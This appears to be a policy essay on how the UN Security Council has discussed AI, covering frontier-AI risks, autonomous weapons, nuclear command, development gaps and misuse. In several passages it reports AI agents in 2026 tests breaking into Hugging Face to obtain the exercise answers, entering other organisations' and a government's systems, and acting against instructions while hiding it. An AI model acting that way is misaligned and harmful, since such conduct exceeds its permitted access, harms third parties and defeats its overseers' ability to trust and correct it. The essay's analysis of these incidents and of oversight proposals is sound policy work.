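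Bengio and LeCun do agree that machines will overtake people intellectually. Bengio said this could happen in five to ten years for most mental tasks if current trends continued. LeCun's timing is less clear because two records of his speech punctuate it differently. In the official record, he says that "probably over the next decade or two" such systems will do our bidding and remain under our control, which sounds as if the control might then end. The United Nations' machine transcript, *Ministerial-level briefing on artificial intelligence (AI)*, ends the sentence after "two", which makes the decade or two his estimate of when the systems will arrive. The transcript's version makes better sense, although official records are normally more reliable. LeCun had just said that such systems would not arrive tomorrow, and nothing else in his speech suggests that control would end.

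LeCun told the Council that there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He also thought predictions of a flood of AI-generated disinformation had been overblown. Fleming had shown that AI was producing a great deal of such material, but her figures did not show any effect on readers. Bengio saw more danger in existing systems. He said that some chatbots had contributed to harming people in mental health crises, that AI was already helping with cyberattacks, and that it might make chemical and biological weapons easier to develop.

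LeCun and Bengio disagreed most deeply over whether anyone knows how to make a highly capable system obey. LeCun expected future systems to carry out the tasks people gave them, within guardrails that would work like laws no person could break. This assumes that engineers can write rules an AI system cannot break. Bengio said that scientists do not know how to do that, even for the most advanced existing systems. He believed that if AI's abilities kept growing without a scientific guarantee of safety, people could permanently lose control of it. He wanted governments to plan for this even if the probability was small.

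Some of Bengio's evidence was weaker than the rest. He cited an OpenAI study that found hallucinations, false statements that an AI system presents as fact, to be unavoidable with known designs. This is a good reason not to rely on what such systems say, but a system that gets facts wrong does not necessarily resist correction. On the other side, LeCun's claim that AI systems could not really reason or plan has not held up well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in 2026 had to plan the break-in, and whatever guardrails they had did not stop them. One break-in does not show that people will permanently lose control of AI, but it does count against LeCun's confidence in guardrails.

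The two men's proposals followed from their views of the risk. Both worried about concentrated power, which Bengio listed first among his three main risks, before malicious use and loss of control. LeCun wanted to spread power by giving models away. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, which matters much more if Bengio is right about weapons. Bengio wanted governments to understand what companies were building and to agree on red lines, which he and some 200 other experts and public figures had called for that week. Because rival states would not take each other's word, he also wanted research into ways of verifying agreements on AI, as inspectors do with nuclear agreements. He told the Council that work on suitable software and hardware was under way.

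### Developing countries and access to AI

Bengio's red lines would restrict what developers may build, while many developing countries worried that they would get too little of the technology. Security Council Report observed in its preview of the September debate, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the Council's African members had been especially vocal about this gap in access.

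Algeria saw the gap in AI as a question of sovereignty. Its ambassador, Bendjama, argued in December 2024 that the gap threatened the right of nations to choose their own course. He wanted developing countries to help design the international arrangements for AI security as "equal architects". A year earlier, Sharaf of the United Arab Emirates had warned that the advantage of those who started first could make inequality permanent. He asked for strong arrangements to pass technical know-how on to emerging and developing nations.

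Sierra Leone's ambassador, Kanu, made the closest connection to the Council's work, saying that AI-made disinformation could destabilise societies just recovering from war. He said people in much of Africa were more exposed to it and digital infrastructure was still developing. To protect themselves, they needed their own experts, regulators and laws as well as technology from abroad. Kanu supported the global AI fund that Guterres's advisory board had proposed. Guyana did too, fearing that small developing states would otherwise miss out altogether. Ecuador emphasised secure and affordable internet connections, and Mozambique asked for technical training for women and young people.

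Guterres went further and predicted that a world of AI haves and have-nots would be one of "perpetual instability", but he gave no example of unequal access to technology leading to conflict. Kanu's claim is easier to defend because it concerns a particular weakness in countries the Council already deals with.

Yejin Choi, another Stanford computer scientist, spoke after Bengio in September 2025. LeCun wanted to give large models away and Li wanted governments to pay for more computing power, but Choi wanted to change the technology so that it needed less data and computing. She noted that children acquire common sense by observing the world, without reading endless text from the internet. AI that learned more like this would be cheap enough for many more universities and governments to build. She also said that leading models worked worse in many languages other than English and reflected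 narrow cultural assumptions, and that developers could not fix this by patching finished systems. She asked for public funding of risky research, shared data and computing, and exchanges between researchers in different countries. Her approach would take longer than LeCun's because much of the science does not yet exist, but a free model is of limited use to a country without the computers and connections to run it.

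Lee, who chaired the debate, feared that an extreme technological divide could become a "silicon curtain" worse than the Iron Curtain. Belarus's foreign minister, Ryzhenkov, later used the same image but accused the West of drawing the curtain to gain a military advantage. He demanded access to AI for every country and backed a Chinese plan for a world organisation for AI cooperation. By contrast, Ukraine's foreign minister, who had spoken just before him, feared that Russia would share its battlefield AI with North Korea and Iran, and called for joint action to stop such transfers.

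## What changed when the Council turned to frontier AI in 2026?

France took over the presidency in September 2026 with a modest plan for AI. On 1 September its ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, presented a programme to journalists that included three meetings on general themes, one of which was an informal dialogue on AI in conflict resolution, according to a machine-made transcript from the United Nations (2026). Two weeks later a French diplomat told reporters to expect another meeting on AI, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026), and the Council held it on 23 September. Speakers had raised AI safety at every formal meeting on AI since 2023, alongside disinformation, military uses and access to technology, but this was the first meeting to concentrate on the dangers of increasingly capable systems.

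### AI as a tool for peacemaking

Latvia and France organised the informal dialogue of 2 September. Bonnafont said members could discuss how AI might help monitor ceasefires, support peacekeeping and fight disinformation.

Monitoring a ceasefire is perhaps the hardest of these jobs, because both sides have to accept the result. Software may spot a gun position in a drone image faster than an analyst, but the accused side will want to know who built the software and how it reached that conclusion. Whether members discussed this is unknown, because such dialogues leave no record. The format suits governments that want to compare experiences without defending a position in public.

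### The accidents of the summer

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the briefing on 23 September. A month later he wrote in an essay, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), that he had called it because of serious accidents that summer involving AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic.

During an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get the answers to the exercise OpenAI had set them. The incident lasted from 9 to 13 July. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over those five days. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a public library of software. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude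 models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

These accidents don't fully explain the timing of the meeting. Bonnafont presented a programme with no meeting on AI safety more than six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. But concern kept growing in September. Just as the General Assembly opened its new session, the Scientific Panel published a brief on AI agents that described the July attack. The brief gave governments an account from a body they had created, although most of the underlying records presumably came from the two companies. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) also mentions breaches of government systems by AI agents, and calls from within the industry to slow down. In the Assembly's general debate that month, 128 of 194 speakers brought up AI, compared with only five speakers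 four years earlier.

On the day of the briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed at a press conference in New York that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia has no seat on the Council.

### France's case for involving the Council

France argued at the meeting that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Few small groups have weapons of these kinds, partly because few people know how to make them. If an AI system can supply the missing knowledge, more groups can try. The Council already deals with terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, so by this reasoning frontier AI falls within its remit even if no government misuses it.

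The argument is sound but limited, and the summer's accidents support only part of it. They showed that AI agents can carry out cyberattacks, but not that an AI system can turn an amateur into a biologist. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and practice.

Barrot's essay relies more on the accidents. He writes that AI systems can act outside the limits their designers intended, and that they are a real threat when they do. This is a more unusual argument to put to the Council because the threat requires no terrorist or hostile government. A sceptic could answer that a break-in at one company by another company's software is a matter for the police, the courts and national regulators.

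The Australian case is harder to dismiss in this way, because an American company's system had entered another government's records. If a foreign intelligence service had done this, Australia would have known which government to complain to. With an AI agent, it must first find out whether anyone gave the order, and governments on bad terms may not believe each other's claims that something was an accident. Singapore's foreign minister had warned the Council of such misreadings in 2025. That danger is probably the best reason for the Council to take an interest in accidents, and it does not depend on forecasts of how capable AI will become.

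Barrot's aims went beyond the Council. He said that AI's abilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (尚 and 谭, 2026). He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and establish a global system for governing AI. In his essay, he calls the meeting the first step in a slow but "irreversible" effort to regulate AI. That was optimistic, given that the United States had just opposed new global structures, Russia had insisted on national controls, and China had wanted development to count as much as safety.

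### What the four briefers proposed

The Council's rules allow it to invite outside speakers but not to summon them, though Barrot writes that he decided to summon the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI came in person, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face appeared by video. Yoshua Bengio spoke before them as co-chair of the Scientific Panel. A year earlier, he had warned the Council that scientists did not know how to make advanced AI obey. This time he told ambassadors about cases in which AI agents had acted against their instructions and tried to hide it, and said that a person who did the same would have committed crimes.

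Xinhua gives the fullest account of the speakers' proposals, to which Stanciuc adds Bengio's call for licensing:

| Subject | Bengio | Altman | Amodei | Delangue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Fast reporting and classification; secure channels for warnings | Notification of incidents significant to global security | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces |
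| Technical safety | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks | Common tests for misuse and loss of control; ways to verify commitments | Stronger standards for monitoring |
| Development | Licences for frontier AI | No building without strong evidence of safety | Narrow bans that all countries can support | Wider use of open-source tools |

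All four wanted better incident reporting, but they differed on how much should be disclosed. Delangue's rule would require Anthropic to hand over the complete agent traces, which record each step an agent took, for the four cases it reported. Amodei's would require notification only if a case mattered for global security, and many cases like these would probably not qualify. Altman's secure channels would carry warnings about new threats and weaknesses to governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure, but not to the public. Bengio's common definition would have to come first, because governments cannot compare or count incidents until they agree on what an incident is.

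Full traces may contain the victim's private data, the developer's trade secrets, or details that another attacker could copy. A summary avoids this, but the reader then has to trust the company that wrote it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* that Delangue did not want to rely on trust, mainly because, he said, Hugging Face was the first company to publicly disclose a cyberattack by autonomous agents, although similar incidents had taken place within leading AI companies months earlier. Barrot likewise thought it naive to believe that governments knew of every incident.

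Incident reporting may be the easiest of the four speakers' shared demands for governments to accept. The United States and China had just reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation, even though they disagreed about almost everything else in the chamber.

Amodei gave one example of a narrow ban, an agreement among countries not to use AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means, so few governments would object to the ban, but it would add little law. It could still be useful if states also accepted Amodei's proposal for verification, because the convention has never had inspectors. Verification would be difficult, however, because a laboratory may use the same AI system for vaccines and for weapons. Inspectors would have to examine what people asked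 the system to do as well as what it was able to do.

The deepest disagreement was over who should decide when development has to stop. Altman said that companies should not build a system unless they had strong evidence that they could align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. Taken literally, this rule might already exclude some projects. But unless an outsider judges the evidence, each company will be assessing its own case. A public authority would presumably judge the evidence under Bengio's licensing proposal. Bengio also told the Council that the companies had no convincing technical solutions to the dangers they described.

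Bengio rejected the companies' explanation that competition forces them to continue, saying that the race was the product of their own choices and that they could slow down. He is right that no law compels a company to train its next model, but a company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, and the world would then be little safer. Licensing deals with this problem better than restraint by one company because every developer in a country would face the same requirement. Developers in other countries would not, unless their governments adopted similar rules, and Bengio insisted that no country could contain the risks alone.

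### Delangue's argument for open tools

Delangue, the last to speak, disagreed with the others about what to fear most. He most feared the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers might have better systems than defenders, and a few companies and countries might have better systems than everyone else. He cited the July attack, when his team asked leading closed models for help and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used the American chipmaker Nvidia's adapted version of GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Delangue concluded that the world needed open-source AI to defend itself, and added that such tools were cheaper and better for privacy.

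The episode is good evidence that safeguards can hurt the people they are meant to protect. It is weaker evidence for making powerful models open, since attackers can download the same models and use them without having their requests blocked. A company could instead vet hospitals, banks and software platforms in advance and give their security staff fuller access to a closed model. That would meet much of the defenders' need, but the company would decide who counted as a defender, and Delangue objected to this kind of control by a few firms.

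Delangue also warned against fear. He thought people had described the July attack in human terms and with images from science fiction, and that frightened governments make poor decisions. Other speakers at the session were more alarmed. Altman said that people could "lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that AI might endanger humanity as a whole (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Associated Press). Bengio called the dangers real and imminent. Delangue is right that a vivid story can mislead, but 17,600 unauthorised actions in five days are reason enough for a government to worry.

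### Companies as witnesses and as advisers

Three of the four briefers discussed rules that would affect the companies they ran. FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table* (2026) asks in its headline who will write the rules now that the heads of AI companies sit at the table with states.

The executives' recommendations may have reflected their commercial interests. Delangue's company runs a platform for sharing open models, and he recommended open models, much as LeCun had done while working for Meta. Altman and Amodei wanted common standards, which large developers can meet more easily than small ones and which might spare their companies from following different rules in every country. Their warnings may also work as advertising, because saying that a product could threaten humanity implies that it is powerful. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected the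 warnings were a marketing stunt. Amodei gave them some grounds for suspicion when he told the Council about a molecular discovery his company had announced, which had possible uses in gene therapy but which the ambassadors were not equipped to assess.

However, the companies have the evidence. OpenAI, which ran the test that led to the July attack, has records of what its agents did, and Hugging Face has records of the damage. The Council has no AI inspectors or laboratory, so it would know much less without these companies. Their admissions also went against their interests, since telling governments that a company's product broke into someone else's computers has no obvious sales benefit. Bengio, who sells no AI system, said that the behaviour was well documented and that independent experts had validated it.

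The Council therefore had better reason to believe the companies about the accidents than about the remedies. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, took their testimony to mean that they could not prevent a disaster by themselves, and he agreed. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Altman had similarly told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and that governments accountable to their people had to shape them. Miliband's reading is fair, although a company can want governments to act and still hope to influence what they do.

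The choice of speakers limited what the Council learned more than the companies' self-interest did. No Chinese developer spoke, although Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself and Chinese companies presumably have accidents too. The Council also did not hear from a public body that tests AI systems, which could have explained how far outsiders can check a company's statements.

### Follow-up outside the Council

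The briefing produced no text on AI, although the Council issued a statement on counter-terrorism that month. Britain and France continued to pursue the issue in other forums. Miliband announced that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, and would seek a single set of global safety standards. No G20 member has a veto, but the United States, China and Russia all belong to the group, so he will face the same disagreements there.

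France chose to make a public appeal, the *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificiel* ("Paris Call"), which its presidency published on 9 November (Élysée, 2026). It opens by reaffirming a shared interest and a common responsibility in developing advanced AI that is safe, secure and useful. Willing governments can support such an appeal without waiting for the others, and it does not bind those that stay out.

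The Council did make one organisational change. A new informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report. The group is closer than the September dialogue to the working group Yi Zeng proposed in 2023. But Yi had scientists in mind, and "experts" in the Council are often the diplomats who follow a subject for their governments.

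### Guterres's proposals at the November debate

Six days after the group met, the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. The theme covered drones and disinformation as well as frontier AI. According to the UN's preview of the debate, a July review by Guterres had made closing the technology gap in peace operations a priority. Despite the broad theme, Guterres used his speech to set out what he wanted governments to do about the most advanced AI systems.

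Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify its risks, and the safeguards they require. He also asked them to work towards an international framework for managing the risks, with credible and independent oversight. He did not say what the baselines should contain, but the September proposals would supply some of the content, such as shared tests for loss of control and a duty to report incidents. His call for independent oversight goes further than Altman's and Amodei's requests for common standards, because a company can test itself against a common standard and pass with no outsider present.

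He wanted states to do this work through the General Assembly's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. He described a narrower duty for the Council, which was to ensure that competition over new technologies does not destabilise international peace. He added that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. He did not name any countries, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are both permanent members of the Council.

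Guterres also named three risks to peace. The first was the growing use of AI on the battlefield, including to choose targets. The second was false information, since parties that cannot agree on the facts will struggle to agree on peace terms. The third was an uncontrolled AI race, driven by commerce and rivalry between states. He linked the race to AI's use of minerals, energy and water, and said that demand for them was already inflaming tensions within communities and between countries. Of his points about frontier AI, this was the closest to the Council's earlier work, which included a 2007 discussion of natural resources and conflict. But he gave no example of a dispute between states that AI's demand for resources had caused or clearly worsened.

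Days after the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons fell short, he asked states only to start treaty negotiations urgently, a more modest request than the deadline he set in 2023 for concluding them.

Guterres directed his strongest words at the companies, saying that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, and that the same standard must apply to AI. Nuclear energy is an awkward example because the main treaties on nuclear accidents make a plant's operator pay for the damage and largely shield the firm that built the reactor. Aviation fits better, since an authority must approve a design before airlines can fly it, and can ground the aircraft if a fault appears later. A government could treat a closed AI system in much the same way, as long as it runs on computers that its developer controls. But nobody can recall an open model,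 so governments that accept both Guterres's demand for accountability and Delangue's case for openness would have to do most of their checking before release.

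## What have members said about AI in war?

War is the use of AI closest to the Council's ordinary work, and speakers raised it at each of the three formal meetings on AI from 2023 to 2025. Nearly all wanted people to stay in control of weapons, but they disagreed about whether this requires a new treaty and about which wars to mention. They said little about what control means in practice.

### A ban on autonomous weapons

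Humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, sets three main requirements for attackers. They must distinguish fighters from civilians (distinction), avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain (proportionality), and take care to check targets and spare civilians (precaution). Much of the argument about autonomous weapons is over whether a machine can meet these requirements.

Malta told the Council in July 2023 that AI cannot make the human-like decisions needed to apply the legal principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. According to the UN Security Council record, Malta wanted to ban lethal autonomous weapons that use AI and to regulate only systems that fully respect the law. Ecuador asked for a binding framework that would prohibit such weapons wherever states could not ensure enough human control or respect for the three principles. Algeria and Mozambique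 wanted binding rules for military AI in general. In September 2025 Pakistan called for a ban on military AI without "meaningful human control", and Portugal, which was not a Council member, backed a treaty ban.

At the same debate, Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, made a moral argument against autonomous weapons. She said that soldiers may feel guilt and sometimes apologise to the people they harmed, but nobody can beg an algorithm for mercy. A defender of these weapons could reply that machines do not kill out of fear or revenge either. She also repeated an unnamed expert's argument, which is harder to answer, that armed forces may use autonomy to reduce or deflect human responsibility for killing.

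In 2023, Ghana conceded that states developing AI weapons might sincerely want to lose fewer people in war. But it argued, citing the history of nuclear weapons, that rivals would build their own until the advantage disappeared.

### Rules without a treaty, or no new rules

The United States preferred voluntary rules. In 2023 it asked governments to endorse a political declaration that military AI must operate under a human chain of command and that states should take steps to limit accidents and unintended bias. By December 2024, according to a United Nations transcript, nearly 60 governments had endorsed such guidelines. Britain and Japan welcomed the declaration, and South Korea promoted a similar set of principles from a summit it had hosted in Seoul. These texts are not legally binding, and governments that endorse them can also support a treaty.

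The American position had changed by September 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Council that the United States would hold its national security AI to the standards in American law, but he did not mention the declaration.

France and China do not clearly belong to either camp. France wanted the expert group in Geneva to prepare a "regulatory instrument" on autonomous weapons, but did not say whether it should be binding. China wanted to prevent lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention, but did not tell the Council whether this would require a treaty.

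No member argued outright at these three meetings that existing humanitarian law is enough, though Russia came closest. In December 2024 Russia said it was premature to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI, and noted that the Geneva group had not even agreed on terminology. The following year it objected that a small group of countries would decide which uses counted as responsible. There is a reasonable legal argument that new rules are unnecessary, since it is already unlawful to use a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Switzerland accepted that existing law applies in full to AI, but wanted new prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons.

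How much a treaty would add to existing law depends on its wording, and Guterres has worded his proposal in two ways. His 2023 version covered weapons that work without human control or oversight "and which cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law. If a weapon had to meet both conditions, the treaty would mostly repeat existing law. In September 2025, according to the United Nations transcript, he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons "operating without human control" and left out the second condition. That ban would cover even a weapon that obeyed the law as well as a soldier does. He may only have been shortening his text, but negotiators would have to choose between the two versions.

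States have missed Guterres's 2026 deadline for the treaty. France had told the Council a year earlier that the Geneva group's work must continue beyond 2026, so at least one permanent member was already planning for a later date. In August 2026, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, appealed for urgent rules and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 24 November, Guterres told the Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future", as Global Issues reports. Treaty negotiations had still not begun.

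### How software proposes targets

Unlike an autonomous weapon, targeting software only recommends targets, and a person decides whether to strike. Systems differ, but the process usually runs roughly like this:

1. Armed forces collect data, such as drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and the locations of mobile phones.
2. Developers train the software on examples that analysts have labelled, such as pictures of rocket launchers or the phone habits of known fighters.
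3. The software searches new data for similar patterns and gives each vehicle, building or person a score.
4. Commanders decide how high a score must be, and the software lists everything above that level.
5. An operator checks each entry, weighs the likely harm to civilians, and approves or rejects it.
6. A crew or a drone carries out the strike.

People use judgement when they label the examples, set the required score and approve the targets. Political debate focuses on approval, but the earlier choices affect every name on the list.

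In an imaginary town of 100,000 people, 1,000 are fighters. Software that recognises 90 percent of the fighters and mistakes only 1 percent of the civilians for fighters will list 900 fighters and 990 civilians. More than half the people on the list are civilians, even though the software is right about 99 percent of the civilians it examines. Commanders make a decision about civilian lives when they set the score required for listing someone, before any operator has seen a name. A higher score removes civilians from the list but also lets more fighters escape.

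Brazil warned in 2023 that AI's results depend on the data people give it, or "garbage in, garbage out". Two years later, Liechtenstein applied the point to AI targeting tools, saying that bias in them could produce legally and ethically unacceptable results.

Denmark suggested that AI could combine data from satellites, drones and sensors to track troops and artillery during a ceasefire, and alert UN staff to movements. An army could use such alerts to choose targets. Because peacekeepers and armies could use much the same software, it would be hard to ban, and any rule would have to address how people use the results.

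### Which wars members named

Slovenia spoke most directly about a particular war. In December 2024 its representative told the Council that, according to reports he did not specify, AI was helping to identify targets in Gaza, particularly in crowded residential areas, and that many civilians had died as a result. Even if the reports were accurate, AI would only partly explain the deaths, since commanders also choose the bombs and decide how many civilian deaths to accept. At the same meeting Guyana cited reports from the Middle East of drones watching civilians and sometimes attacking them, but did not name a country.

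In September 2025, Pirc Musar described Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine as testing grounds for new military technology. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said that in his country's conflict with India in May 2025, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions and fast cruise missiles against another for the first time. Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area before diving at a target. Klare reports this as the first use of autonomous weapons between nuclear powers, but some loitering munitions leave the choice of target to an operator, and Asif did not say how these worked.

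Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, was the only one of these speakers to describe his own country's use of AI in any detail. According to the United Nations transcript of the resumed debate, Ukraine used AI in air defence and to withstand Russian jamming, and had begun testing it for clearing mines. He accused Russia of using AI to kill and destroy. Latvia's foreign minister agreed that using AI for self-defence differs from using it for aggression. This distinction is a fair basis for deciding whom to help, but it does not determine which weapons are acceptable, because humanitarian law applies equally to both sides in a war.

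The five permanent members did not link AI on the battlefield to any particular war at these meetings. In 2023, France mentioned Russia's war against Ukraine, but only to give an example of disinformation. The omission is unsurprising, since Russia is fighting in Ukraine and other permanent members arm some of the parties to current wars.

Guterres has also avoided naming particular wars. In December 2024 he said that algorithms had "reportedly" already played a part in life-and-death decisions, and in November 2026, according to Xinhua, he called today's wars "proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting". Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, named no war either but went further, saying that in current wars human fingers are often not on the triggers, because armed forces need to deal with so many targets so quickly.

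The Council had heard serious allegations but very little evidence. In September 2025, Sierra Leone pointed out a clear lack of data on how armed forces use AI and with what effects, and proposed a worldwide survey. The survey would depend on what governments were willing to disclose, but it would give members more evidence than unnamed reports do.

### Nuclear warning and command

A country that fears a nuclear attack has little time to decide what to do. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one between neighbours such as India and Pakistan would take a few minutes. In that time satellites and radar must detect the launch, officers must judge whether the alarm is real, and a leader must decide whether to respond.

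AI could combine satellite and radar data faster, which would give leaders more time to think. Michael Kratsios of the United States saw speed as an advantage and promised "better, faster decision making" for soldiers and statesmen. Khawaja Asif of Pakistan feared that AI would shorten the time for decisions and leave less room for diplomacy.

He has a point, because a government may lose the time that AI saves. If it believes that its rival can decide faster, it may plan to act sooner. AI may also speed up conventional attacks, leaving a leader less time before losing the ability to respond. Developers have no real nuclear attacks on which to train a warning system, so it could misread an unusual event, and an officer with two minutes left may be reluctant to question a high-confidence alarm. Asif also noted that the cruise missiles in the conflict with India could carry either nuclear or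 conventional warheads, so the country under attack would have to guess which.

Balakrishnan said that nuclear deterrence assumes the people on the other side value their lives and hesitate before doing something irreversible. If governments hand strategic decisions to AI, he said, that assumption may no longer hold.

The permanent members have made some promises about this, but not all of them have made the same one:

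- *The United States and China:* Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this to the Council the following month.
- *The United States, Britain and France:* In 2022 they jointly promised to keep people in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use.
- *Russia:* It told the Council that AI must never dominate human beings, but made no specific promise about nuclear weapons at the three meetings.

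The 2022 promise is broader than the statement by Biden and Xi, because the word "informing" means it also covers warning systems. If a president had three minutes to act on a machine's false alarm, the decision would still comply with the Biden-Xi statement because a human made it. Neither promise is a treaty or provides for inspections.

In December 2024, Guterres said that states must avoid integrating AI with nuclear weapons "at all costs", and in November 2026 he called AI's possible use in nuclear command and communications "a recipe for catastrophe". His position goes well beyond leaving the final decision to a person. Brazil had warned in 2023 against linking nuclear weapons to AI at all.

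### Twenty seconds per target

Suppose the army outside the imaginary town gives one operator the list of 1,890 people. The operator sees a name, a location and a score, and approves each strike after twenty seconds, finishing the list in ten and a half hours. If the operator instead spent half an hour examining the underlying evidence for each person, the work would take 945 hours, or nearly six months of working weeks. An army at war has a strong incentive to choose the faster method.

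A person approves every strike, so most speakers could say that humans remain in control. But the standards that they have put to the Council give different answers:

| Speaker | Standard | Would twenty seconds be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 | No lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention | Yes |
| France, 2025 | No life-or-death decisions by a weapon "without any human control" | Yes, read literally |
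| United States, 2023 | Accountability to a human chain of command | Probably, if an officer answers for the strikes |
| Panama, 2025 | Effective intervention, with human oversight at every critical stage | Doubtful |
| Brazil, 2023, and Pakistan, 2025 | Meaningful human control | Depends on what "meaningful" requires |
| Yi Zeng, 2023 | Adequate, effective and responsible control, without overloading the operator | Almost certainly not |

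None of these speakers said how long an operator should have to review a target, what evidence the operator must see, or whether someone who rejects many targets should fear for their job. They also did not say who is to blame for a mistaken strike. The operator can say that the software gave the target a high score, and the commander can say that the operator approved it. Guterres warned in November 2026 against letting AI become this kind of "convenient alibi".

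A minimum time for approval would not solve the problem by itself. The crew of an air defence system may have only seconds to approve a shot at an incoming missile, which is much easier to accept because the target is a missile. People exercise most of their control over such a system beforehand, by limiting where, when and at what it may fire. A useful definition would have to cover both those earlier decisions and the final approval.

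At the September 2026 meeting, Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must control how AI functions but said that each state should decide on its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭. Any army could then declare twenty seconds of human review sufficient. The ban that Guterres wants might not prevent this either, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval is not fully autonomous.

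## What have members said about misuse and loss of control?

Apart from the use of AI on the battlefield, Council members have worried mainly about misuse of AI and loss of control over it. Until 2026 they spoke far more about misuse. In July 2023 all fifteen members mentioned some form of misuse, while only three clearly warned that AI itself might escape control.

### Terrorism

China made perhaps the strongest statement about terrorists using AI. In July 2023 its ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that misuse of AI by terrorist or extremist forces would be "a significant threat to international peace and security", according to the Council's record. This is close to the wording that allows the Council to order sanctions, although he did not ask for any. In September 2025 China urged the Council to promote a joint international response to such misuse.

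Other members warned about terrorists and extremists. In 2023 Ghana said that terrorist groups in Africa might be experimenting with drones. Ecuador said in 2024 that terrorist groups could use AI to recruit, coordinate and incite violence. A year later Panama said that extremists were already using AI to radicalise people, recruit them and raise money, and that they exploited online platforms and video games to find vulnerable people. None of the three countries named a group or gave a figure.

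Yemen has no seat on the Council, but its vice president accused the Houthis, the armed movement his government is fighting, of using AI to spread false propaganda, according to the United Nations transcript of the 2025 debate. He also blamed the group's access to this technology for attacks on shipping. He did not say how AI had contributed to those attacks, and missiles and remotely piloted drones can hit ships without it.

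The Council returned to the subject on 11 September 2026, at a counter-terrorism briefing on the 25th anniversary of the attacks on the United States. UN News, in a preview that Global Issues reprinted, expected the briefers to concentrate on militants' growing use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms to recruit members and plan attacks. Both the preview and Panama's account describe AI as helping militants with work they already did, such as recruiting online. The preview gives no figures on whether groups that use AI recruit more people or carry out more attacks than they otherwise would, which the Council would need to know to judge how much AI adds.

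For the occasion, members also negotiated the Council's first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. The talks were reportedly tense, partly over which groups to mention and partly over new wording on technology.

### Cyberattack

In December 2024, Antony Blinken warned that AI lets hackers make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace. The Council cannot hold anyone responsible for an attack of unknown origin. France had pointed out in 2023 that AI systems can themselves be targets, so an attacker may be able to exploit a victim's system without having a good one of their own.

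According to the United Nations transcript of Blinken's meeting, South Korea said that AI could worsen cyberattacks by irresponsible actors such as North Korea, which it said was stealing cryptocurrency to pay for weapons of mass destruction. In 2025 the president of Poland, which was not a Council member, said that his country faced daily cyberattacks, mainly from Russia, and had confirmed more than 100,000 incidents in the previous year. Neither country said how many of these thefts or incidents involved AI.

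The evidence for the warnings about misuse became much stronger in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was an accident, and there is no sign that anyone ordered it. But someone who wanted such a break-in could presumably get one from a system of similar ability, if its safeguards failed or it had none.

### Disinformation

Panama called AI-made falsehoods "a direct threat to international peace and security" in 2025 because they undermine public trust, especially in fragile countries and those in conflict. Bangladesh, which was not on the Council, said a false story can spread very quickly in a country as densely populated as its own and have serious consequences offline.

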